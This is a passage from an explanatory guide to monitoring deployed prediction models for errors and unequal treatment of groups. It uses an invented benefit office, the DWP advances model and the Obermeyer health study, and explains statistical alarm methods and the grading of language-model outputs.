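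Finding this kind of bias requires an absolute standard, such as the documented 5%, or a comparison between groups. Even the group's measured 8% may be too low, because officers who are still too quick to question the group's applications will uphold some flags they should clear. A better standard is a fresh decision on the same cases by someone who has seen neither the model's output nor the first officer's decision.

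### Outcomes that nobody sees

The benefit office checks only the applications its model flags, so it doesn't learn the right answer for the rest. Similarly, the bank in an earlier example never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The model's decisions determine which outcomes are known, so the cases with known outcomes are not typical of the rest.

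This can make a failing model look better. If the model stopped recognising a common kind of faulty application, it would flag fewer cases, and the false-flag rate would not rise. A model that flagged nothing would have a false-flag rate of zero. Waiting for more outcomes wouldn't correct this, because they too would come only from flagged applications.

Some models also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a hospital model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and doctors treat the patient, who recovers. The record then shows a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate the more lives its predictions help save. The opposite can happen at the benefit office, where an officer who knows that the model flagged an application may keep searching until they find a minor mistake, which makes the flag look justified.

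The office can deal with this by hiding the flag from the officer. A hospital can't ignore a warning to see what happens, but it can run a silent trial before release or compare patients who scored just below the alert threshold with those just above it. The two groups should be similar apart from the alert, although the hospital will learn little from them about patients with very high scores.

### A random audit sample

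The remedy for missing outcomes is to check some cases the model did not flag. Suppose the office draws 200 unflagged applications at random each week and mixes them with the flagged ones, so that officers can't tell which are which. If officers find four faulty applications among the 200, the estimated fault rate for unflagged applications is 2%.

One week's estimate is rough. With four faults in 200 checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Ten weeks at the same proportion, or 40 faults in 2,000 checks, would narrow the range to about 1.4% to 2.7%. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, so halving it takes four times as many.

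Those checks take half an hour each, so checking 200 applications a week takes 100 hours, the work of two to three full-time officers. Some applicants will also wait up to four weeks longer for a decision, though nearly all of those in the sample have done nothing wrong. A bank would have to grant some loans against its model's recommendation, and would lose money on those that borrowers failed to repay.

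A small group needs extra sampling. A group that submits 5% of applications would account for about ten of the 200 sampled, too few to support firm conclusions even after several months. The office could draw 100 applications from that group and 100 from everyone else, then weight the results by each group's share of all applications when it calculates the overall rate.

To reduce the work, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the cases that look least like the training data. In their experiments, labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the full sample was enough to approximate accuracy well. This suits a sudden shift, because it directs the checks to the unfamiliar cases. It would do little to reveal a bias present since release, because the wrongly treated applications may look ordinary. A sample chosen this way also gives no fair estimate of the overall error rate. The office would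 still need to check some cases drawn at random and have a second officer decide a portion of them independently, since an audit by the same officers repeats any bias in their judgement.

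## How is unequal treatment of groups detected in live use?

The benefit office's overall false-flag rate is 5.15%, close enough to the documented 5% that nobody would investigate it. The overall rate is an average of the group rates, each weighted by the group's share of applications:

$$0.05\times 8\% + 0.95\times 5\% = 5.15\%$$

Because the group submits only 5% of applications, each extra percentage point in its rate adds 0.05 points to the overall rate. The group's rate would have to reach 25% before the overall rate reached 6%. The 15 extra false flags a week are also hard to notice, because chance alone often moves the weekly total by 20 in either direction.

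To find the fault, the office has to calculate the rate for each group separately. Even then, the choice of groups can hide a difference. For example, among four groups of equal size, the false-flag rate might be 8% for both older men and younger women, but 2% for both older women and younger men. The rate would then be 5% for men, for women, for older people and for younger people. Only a breakdown by age and sex together would reveal the difference. However, finer breakdowns make false alarms more likely because they produce smaller groups and more comparisons.

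### What to compare

Besides the false-flag rate, the office can compare groups on several other measures. Some of them need the random audit of unflagged applications.

| Measure, calculated for each group | What a gap between groups can reveal | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged applications divided by all applications | One group faces more checks | The model's outputs |
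| Precision: flagged applications found faulty, divided by all flagged | A flag is weaker evidence against one group | Outcomes of flagged applications |
| False-positive rate: sound applications flagged, divided by all sound ones | Honest applicants in one group face more checks | Outcomes of flagged applications and of a random sample of the rest |
| False-negative rate: faulty applications missed, divided by all faulty ones | The model overlooks more faults in one group | The same |
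| Calibration within groups: the share of faulty applications at each score | The same score means different things for different groups | Scores, and outcomes across the range of scores |

The most important measure depends on how each kind of error affects people. A missed tumour can be fatal, so a hospital would look first at false-negative rates, while in police face recognition a false match can lead officers to stop the wrong person.

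Selection rates are the easiest measure to obtain but the hardest to interpret. A higher rate for one group may come from a fault in the model, or the group may have a higher proportion of faulty applications. Equal rates don't show that the model treats groups equally, because it could pick out the faulty applications in one group and flag the same proportion of another at random.

### Why the measures conflict

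When groups differ in their true rates, a model generally cannot satisfy all these measures at once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications in group A are faulty, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose also that the model finds 80% of the faulty applications in each group, and that half of its flags in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 80 | 160 |
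| Sound applications flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 16% | 32% |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

Precision and false-negative rates show equal treatment. Yet a person in group B who has done nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to face a check. The arithmetic forces this result. If *p* is the true share of faulty applications, *v* the precision and *m* the false-negative rate, then

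$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags a sound application or never finds a faulty one. The office could equalise these rates by raising the score at which it flags group B's applications, but it would then miss more of that group's faulty applications.

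An office that calculates every measure will therefore usually find at least one gap and at least one reassuring figure. It should decide which measure matters and how large a gap it will accept before it sees the results. Otherwise it can defend almost any model by choosing the measure afterwards.

### When the label carries the bias

All the measures except the selection rate compare the model's output with a recorded answer. If the record is biased in the same way as the model, the comparison may show no gap.

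The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra help, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one used at a large academic hospital. The researchers had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with the patients' diagnoses, test results and costs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th.

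The researchers used a form of calibration as their measure. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill and found that they were not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Less is spent on care for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Accurate cost predictions therefore gave the two groups nearly the same average score (52nd percentile for Black patients, 50th for White patients). An auditor who checked the scores against cost would have found little wrong, because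 the costs already reflected the unequal spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the prediction target so that it was no longer based on cost alone reduced bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

Diagnoses are an imperfect standard too, since people with less access to care may have more undiagnosed illness, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Physical measurements depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they also pointed to worse health among the Black patients, whose average systolic blood pressure was 130.3 compared with 126.6.

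The benefit office could make the same mistake with its officers' decisions. If officers wrongly upheld another 15 of the group's flags each week, the group's recorded false-flag rate would fall from 8% to 5% and the gap would disappear, even though more applicants would be treated unjustly. An independent second decision would expose this only if the second officer didn't share the first one's prejudice.

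### A benefit model in live use

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model similar to the invented one. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model scores these requests for risk of fraud and refers the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

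The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers that year and compares groups on selection rate (the share of requests that the model referred) and precision (the share of referrals that staff then refused). Each figure is a relative likelihood, the group's rate divided by a comparison group's rate, so a value of 2 means twice as likely. The department describes values outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

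| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
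| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem is with claimants aged 55 to 65. The model referred them nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, yet their referrals were much less likely to be correct. The figure of 49.24 for the oldest group is less reliable because it rests on only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages and said it would retrain it. It also judged that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and kept the model in use.

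The two ratios can also be combined to compare false-flag rates, which matter more to an honest claimant. If *R* is a group's relative likelihood of referral, *C* its relative likelihood of a correct referral, and *v* the precision for the comparison group, then the group's relative false-flag rate is

$$R\times\frac{1-Cv}{1-v}$$

When *C* is below 1, this is larger than *R*. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be referred by the model and then have their requests approved by staff. For non-UK nationals the ratio was about 2.3 or somewhat higher.

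The same calculation casts doubt on one of DWP's tests, which counts it as a good result when both ratios lie on the same side of 1, as they do for couples. The model referred couples less often than single claimants, but those referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. If more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, couples faced more unnecessary checks than single claimants did. The published tables give the ratios without the underlying percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

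To guard against biased labels, the department gives staff a mixture of high-risk and control cases without showing them risk scores or telling them which cases came from the model. This should stop them from deferring to the model, but they could still be too suspicious of foreign claimants, in which case the reassuring 0.97 for non-UK nationals would be too high. Staff also check a random sample of low-risk requests for missed fraud, but the published assessment gives no false-negative rates by group.

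The nationality gap persists even though nationality is apparently not an input. The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model with *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). After seeing classified material, it was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model, and it took no further action. This is compatible with the gap, because a model can refer more foreign nationals by relying on other details that are more common among them. Leaving out a field therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. The watchdog's remit covers only citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries, while the figure of 2.27 pools all non-UK nationals and could hide large differences between them.

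Outsiders had to press for this information. Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had cited an earlier fairness analysis without publishing its results. The charity later obtained an internal analysis under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* also reports disparities in analyses of the department's pilot models.

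The department is now testing another model, which selects existing claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, as saying that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures for advances show the same pattern for age and nationality, but the advances model referred people who reported an illness or disability about a third as often as others. The question about illness or disability does not match the legal definition of disability, so the lab's statement and the figures may cover different people as well as different tools.

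An unnecessary referral usually causes a claimant only a short delay, with a median of one day for referred requests that staff approved. The assessment does not measure how often staff wrongly refused an advance, which would do more harm to someone with no other income. The financial benefit is also modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

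### Gaps that open after release

A group comparison made at release can go out of date. Suppose an update raises the false-flag rate from 5% to 8% for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and lowers it from 5% to 4.8% for everyone else. The overall rate falls to 4.96%, so the update looks like an improvement.

Naveed and colleagues describe the same possibility in a recommendation system, where accuracy in offline tests holds steady while outcomes for a protected group get worse. In medicine, *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* cites work by Gichoya and colleagues (2023) on a system that was less accurate for under-represented patients, a bias its developers had not identified. Hospitals have particular reason to repeat the comparison because a new scanner, treatment or referral rule may reach one group of patients before another.

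The deployer should therefore chart each group's rate over time and watch for lines that move apart.

### When nobody recorded the group

All these comparisons require the deployer to know which group each person belongs to. The deployer often lacks this information, because applicants never gave it or because the deployer chose not to hold it.

The simplest way to find out which groups people belong to is to ask them in a voluntary survey. Universal Credit claimants receive optional equality questions, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants respond. Too few responded among those the model had referred, so the department could analyse only one characteristic protected by British equality law: age, which it calculates from dates of birth. It has no equivalent results for race, religion or sex.

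Survey results can be misleading even when the response rate is high. Suppose 60% of the benefit office's applicants answer a survey, except that only 30% of the group's falsely flagged members do, because being flagged made them distrust the office. Of the group's 40 false flags, 12 remain in the data, along with 276 of its other 460 applications. The measured rate is 12 out of 288, or 4.2%, and the group appears to be falsely flagged less often than average. Asking everyone at the time of application, before any decision, removes this particular distortion. The office should also keep the answers away from the officers and the model.

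A deployer without survey answers can estimate membership from names and addresses. Suppose census tables show that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to a group, and that an applicant's district is home to 4% of the group's members but only 1% of everyone else. The surname gives odds of 0.30 to 0.70, and the district multiplies them by four:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.04}{0.01}\approx 1.71$$

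Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 63%. The method assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Marriage, adoption and mixed ancestry cause errors, and some groups have no distinctive surnames. Names don't indicate whether someone is disabled.

Even a fairly accurate method of estimating group membership can make a gap look much smaller than it is when the group is small. Suppose the method correctly identifies 400 of the 500 group members who apply each week, but also wrongly includes 5% of the other 9,500 applicants, or 475 people. More than half of the estimated group are then non-members. If the true gap in false-flag rates is 3 percentage points, the measured gap is only about 1.3 points, with a rate of about 6.4% for the estimated group and 5.0% for everyone else.

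That calculation assumes the method's errors are unrelated to how the model treats people. If the model treats group members with recognisable names worse than other members, perhaps because they live in districts with poor scanners, the estimated gap can be too large instead. A small survey in which people state their own group would let the office measure these errors and correct for some of them. The estimates suit comparisons between large numbers of people but are too unreliable for decisions about any one person.

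In the EU, a deployer may process data on race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation only on specific legal grounds, because these are among the special categories of personal data. Age, sex and nationality are not special categories, but ordinary data-protection rules still apply to them.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that allows the provider of a high-risk system to process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits. The provider must first show that other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

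The 2024 exception named only providers, although deployers often hold the live results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class, in the package that led to the 2026 amendments. A deployer that wants to rely on the exception needs to check how the amended text applies to deployers.

### Tests that change only the name

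A paired test doesn't require existing data on group membership, because the tester decides which group each case appears to belong to. The tester copies a real or realistic case, changes only a detail that signals the group, such as the name, submits both versions and compares the results. Economists have long used this method to study employers by sending them matched job applications under different names.

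If a predictive model always gives the same score to the same input, any difference in scores within a pair must come from the marker. The test can show that a name affects decisions, but if the scores match, the group may still be treated unequally for another reason. If the benefit office's model never receives the applicant's name, changing it will have no effect, and the group's false-flag rate will still be 8%. The cause may be that the software loses a field from the form the group tends to use. To find that fault, the office would have to copy the same application onto both forms and compare the scores.

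Paired tests of language models need more care because the models' replies can vary even when the request doesn't. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 job applications, each under two names associated with different groups, and asks the model whether to interview the applicant. The model's answer differs in 40 pairs. It rejects the applicant only under the first name in 28 of those pairs and only under the second in the other 12. The net disadvantage for the first name is 16 interviews in 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

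The 40 differing answers alone would not prove unequal treatment, because some would have differed even with identical names. To measure this background variation, the tester can run pairs whose two names are associated with the same group. Using many names for each group also helps, because a single name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, and the model may be responding to age or class instead.

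A model may also behave differently when asked a bare question about two short CVs than when following the long instructions that an employer gives its recruitment software, so the tester should send the test cases through the deployed system with its usual instructions. For advice or other open-ended text, the tester also has to decide what counts as worse treatment. For example, the replies for two names could be equally long and polite, but one could recommend a lower salary.

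A deployer can repeat the same pairs every week and after every update. Because the cases stay fixed, any change in the results beyond random variation must come from the system, whereas live group rates also change with the mix of applicants.

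## When is a change large enough to raise an alarm?

Even if the benefit office's model worked as documented, its false-flag rate would rarely be exactly 5% in any one week. An alarm rule has to separate this chance variation from the effect of a fault. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault for weeks, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

### How far chance can move a rate

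The standard error measures how far a rate typically strays from its true value by chance. If the true rate is *p* and the *n* cases are independent of one another, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to one week at the office, taking the documented 5% as the true rate.

| | Applications | Measured rate | Standard error | Distance above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
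| All applicants | 10,000 | 5.15% | 0.22 points | 0.7 standard errors |
| The group with the fault | 500 | 8% | 0.97 points | 3.1 standard errors |
| A smaller group with the same fault | 100 | 8% | 2.18 points | 1.4 standard errors |

When counts are large, chance variation in a rate follows a bell curve. The measured rate will be more than two standard errors above the true rate about 2.3% of the time, and more than three above it about 0.13% of the time. The group of 500 therefore stands out after one week, but the group of 100 does not, because a group of that size with a true rate of 5% would have eight or more false flags in about one week in eight.

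More data can settle whether the smaller group's false-flag rate is above 5%. Over five weeks, the group submits 500 applications and has about 40 false flags, where the office expects 25. Its rate is therefore about 8%, which is 3.1 standard errors above 5%.

These figures overstate the evidence for a change if errors come in clusters, as they would if one faulty scanner spoiled a whole batch of forms. Pan and colleagues found this effect in records of how often each company's self-driving cars left autonomous mode during testing in California. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, which was 1.9 standard errors from no change. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after correcting for this, the fall was only 1.3 standard errors from no change. The same clustering at the benefit office would reduce the group's 3.1 to about 2.2. The office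 can check for clustering by comparing the actual variation in weekly counts with the variation the formula predicts.

### How false alarms multiply

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one week out of 20 on average. If the office runs it on fresh data every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%$$

Retesting as data accumulate also inflates the error rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard statistical bound designed to fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon passed 10%.

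*Who Drifted* (2026) found the same problem with language models that grade other models' answers. A conventional test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one data set and 67% in another. In 16 of 60 runs on the first data set, the test's apparent success was luck, because the alarm came before the change it was supposed to detect. A test designed for repeated checks had a false-alarm rate of 3%.

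Widely used drift detectors don't necessarily limit false alarms over repeated checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that some rely on rules of thumb or on tests designed to be run only once. Another, ADWIN, limits false alarms within each window of data, but the number of windows keeps growing, so the overall chance of a false alarm can grow too.

False alarms also increase when the office monitors many groups, which it must do to find unequal treatment. Checking 40 groups every week means 2,080 comparisons a year. With no faults, an alarm threshold of two standard errors would produce about 47 false alarms a year, and a threshold of three would produce about 3. Small groups produce more false alarms than this because their counts are skewed upwards. If all 40 groups had 100 applications a week, the threshold of three standard errors would produce about 9 a year.

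The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, the office would have to set the threshold at about 4.1 standard errors. The alarm would then go off for the group of 500 in about one week in five, instead of about one in two with a threshold of three standard errors.

### Adding up small excesses

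A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence from one week to the next. Let *x* be the number of standard errors by which a group's rate exceeds 5% this week. The office updates a running total *S* by the rule

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S+x-k)$$

and raises an alarm when *S* reaches a limit *h*. The allowance *k* removes small excesses that chance could easily produce, and is usually half the shift that the office wants to catch. The group of 100 is 1.4 standard errors above 5% on average, so *k* is 0.7. Here is one possible run with *h* = 4.

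| Week | False flags in 100 applications | *x* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

No single week comes near three standard errors, but the total, *S*, passes 4 in week six. That is a typical delay, because *S* rises by an average of 0.7 a week and 4 ÷ 0.7 is about six. A rule that required three standard errors in a single week would need 12 false flags that week, and would take about ten weeks on average to raise an alarm. Under either rule, the office must also wait up to four weeks for officers' decisions.

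In a group without the fault, *x* averages zero, so *S* tends to fall by 0.7 a week until it reaches the floor. If *x* followed a bell curve, the chart for such a group would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years, and 40 such charts together would raise one about every eight months. The chart can catch a fault that has been present since release because it measures *x* from the documented 5%, not from the group's own results in its early weeks.

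*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as a problem of detecting a change quickly with few false alarms. The change may come from users' prompts, the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves or the policy on what it should refuse.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Another kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. Let *x* now be 1 for an application that the model falsely flags and 0 for any other, and let *p*₀ be the documented rate. After *t* applications, the office calculates the product

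$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+L\,(x_i-p_0)\bigr)$$

and raises an alarm if it reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the office will accept. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, require *L* to lie between 0 and 1/*p*₀, so that the product can't become negative. The office may change *L* as it goes along, but must set it before seeing the next result.

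The product is the amount a gambler would have after starting with £1 and betting that each application will be a false flag, at odds that are fair if the true rate is 5%. If the true rate is 5% or lower, the gambler's money does not grow on average. A gambler with more than a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20 could stop there and have more than £1 on average, which fair odds don't allow. So if the rate is 5% or lower, an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, whether the office looks once a year or after every application.

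For the group of 100, the product grows fastest with *L* = 0.63 if the true rate is 8%. Each false flag multiplies the product by 1.6, and each application without one multiplies it by about 0.968. A week with eight false flags raises it by a factor of about 2.2, so four such weeks bring it past 20.

The delay is much longer if the fault begins later. A week with the expected five false flags halves the product, so after half a year of such weeks it would be about one 80-millionth. If the rate then rose to 8%, the product would take another 26 weeks to reach 20. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by using only recent observations to set *L*, but this makes the test more erratic.

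Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the limit. With weekly starts and α at 5%, this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms. To average at most one false alarm every ten years, the office would have to raise the limit from 20 to 520, and detection would take nearly eight weeks instead of four. The floor at zero in a cumulative-sum chart has a similar effect, because it stops good weeks from pushing the sum so low that a later fault is hidden.

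Timans and colleagues note that their guarantee covers each monitored stream separately. To limit the overall chance of a false alarm across 40 groups to 5%, the office could divide α by 40, which sets the alarm threshold at 800. The average delay for the group of 100 would then be a little over eight weeks. *What Changed?* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only the period up to an alarm, so a deployer who restarts the test after each alarm must divide the permitted error among the restarts. In that paper's benchmark, a betting test had no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

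### Alarms for harm, with few labels or none

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to ignore harmless shifts. It calculates the highest plausible error rate on the original data and the lowest plausible error rate in live use, and raises an alarm when the live rate exceeds the original one by more than a chosen tolerance. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but the test requires the correct answers, which may arrive late. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it blurred, displaced or scribbled-over ones. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only displacement consistently raised the error rate enough to set off the alarm, although the displaced digits arguably look the least damaged to a person.

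Their version for gradual drift tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it responds slowly to a fault that starts late. If a group's error rate rose from 5% to 8% after 26 weeks, the average would take another 13 weeks to reach 6%. Timans and colleagues test the current rate instead. On satellite images from successive years, their method had the shortest detection delays among those with a false-alarm guarantee.

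Labels are often too scarce for either approach. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a second model to label most cases. It then corrects the estimated error rate by the average error those labels cause, measured on a few cases with true labels. This keeps the estimate accurate on average even if the second model is poor. The method raised alarms modestly sooner than using true labels alone. In a test that gradually added noise to images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800. A method without labels raised no alarm. For a question-answering language model, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false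 alarm, which many deployers would find too high.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, test for harmful shifts without live labels. They train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and track how many live cases it flags. On artificial shifts, the test caught 83% of the shifts it would have caught with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years in census data, it caught only 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee requires that the second model doesn't wrongly flag more harmless cases in live use than before, and the researchers accept that this may not always hold exactly. Because the second model uses only inputs, it would miss a change in benefit law.

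These results suggest that it is worth paying for some true labels, even a few each week. A label-free alarm can still give useful early warning, but if it does not go off, that is weak evidence that the model is working.

### Setting the limit from the costs

Naveed and colleagues observe that suitable thresholds depend on a system's goals and the setting in which people use it. Pan and colleagues say that the choice of monitoring method should reflect the consequences of false alarms and of delay. For the cumulative-sum chart on the group of 100, raising *h* by 1 delays detection by about a week and a half and cuts the rate of false alarms to about a quarter.

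Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *c* the cost of each week that a fault goes unnoticed, and *q* the chance that a fault begins in any given week. If false alarms are *A* weeks apart on average and detection takes *D* weeks, the expected cost per week is

$$\frac{F}{A}+q\,c\,D$$

For this chart, the total is lowest when *A* is roughly *F*/(*qc*). Suppose a false alarm takes 60 hours to investigate and a fault begins about once in 200 weeks. The fault causes three extra checks a week, and managers value the harm from each, including the applicant's wait, at ten hours of staff time. Then *c* is 30 hours and the best *A* is about 400 weeks, which corresponds to an *h* of a little over 3. If the fault instead led to wrongly refused payments and did ten times as much harm each week, the best *A* would be about 40 weeks.

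Nobody at the office will know *q* accurately, and putting a price on an applicant's wait is a moral judgement. But any choice of *h* implies such a price, and managers have to state it to do the calculation. They should also add up the alarms from all the charts. Forty charts that each give one false alarm in 400 weeks would together produce one every ten weeks, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore them.

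*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that expected delay shrinks as the harm from a change grows. In the group of 100, the betting test would take nearly 14 weeks to detect a rate of 6.5%, even with *L* adjusted to suit, compared with about four weeks for 8%. Demanding quick detection of tiny excesses would bring many false alarms, so the office should decide what excess would justify action before it chooses a test. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a test that raises an alarm only when the decision in use has become worse than a set tolerance allows. The test runs on fixed review dates, and with enough data its delay after a sudden change is at most about one data window plus the gap between reviews.

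### When one case is enough

Some cases should bypass these tests, most clearly those that would be impossible if the system worked as documented. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), an alarm means that observations no longer fit a model, and a single outcome that the model rules out triggers it at once. If the benefit office finds one applicant's income in another applicant's record, that one case is enough to show that the software is broken. Nearly impossible cases can be almost as conclusive. If the documentation says that a failure occurs at most once in a million uses, the chance of seeing one in the first thousand is at most 0.1%.

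Severity is a separate reason to raise an alarm, because a simple count of failures gives a catastrophic one no more weight than a trivial one. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They note that most failures of AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. They recommend stronger responses to more severe failures, ranging from extra logging, to a pause or human confirmation, to isolating the system.

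A hospital should investigate at once if a patient dies after its model scored an obvious emergency as low risk. The death may fall within the documented error rate, and one case cannot show that the rate has risen. But an investigation takes a few hours, and if the cause is a fault, it could affect the next patient, so waiting for a statistically convincing number of deaths would be indefensible. Before release, the deployer should write a short list of the kinds of cases that require immediate investigation. If staff can add any upsetting case afterwards, they will soon be investigating ordinary errors.

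## How is misbehaviour measured in the traffic of a language model?

The benefit office can check each flag against an officer's decision, but a question put to a language model rarely has a single right answer. If the office also ran a chatbot, an applicant might ask it whether students can claim, and many replies would be acceptable. A bad reply could misstate the rule or include a supposed quotation from a web page that the model never opened. Before anyone can measure misbehaviour in such traffic, they have to choose which behaviours to look for and define what counts as each one.

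The usual measure is prevalence, the share of outputs or conversations that show a behaviour. The figure depends on which of the two is counted. A behaviour that occurs in one reply in 1,000 appears in about 1% of ten-reply conversations.

### From conversations to a rate

The measurement has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of replies, each with the conversation that led up to it. A sample taken from complaints would overstate the rate.
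2. Remove names, account details and other identifying data before anyone reads the text.
3. Give each reply to a grader, a language model with instructions to label one named behaviour. The instructions and the grader must stay fixed, because changing either can move the rate when the monitored model has not changed.
4. Have people label some replies without seeing the grader's labels. This gives the grader's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and its specificity (the share of clean replies it leaves alone).
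5. Report the prevalence with a range that reflects both the sample size and the grader's errors.

Measuring rare behaviours requires very large samples. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 10,000 will contain three or four cases on average, but could contain none or eight. A sample of 700,000 will contain about 245, enough to put the rate between about 31 and 39 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, if the grader makes no mistakes. If no case appears, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about three divided by the sample size.

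### What the grader's mistakes do to the rate

Even if the grader detects 80% of the replies that contain misbehaviour and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones, many of its flags can be false, because clean replies vastly outnumber the rest.

| In 100,000 replies | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Behaviour absent | 100 | 99,865 | 99,965 |
| Total | 128 | 99,872 | 100,000 |

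Only 28 of the 128 flags, or 22%, are right, and the flagged share is nearly four times the true prevalence.

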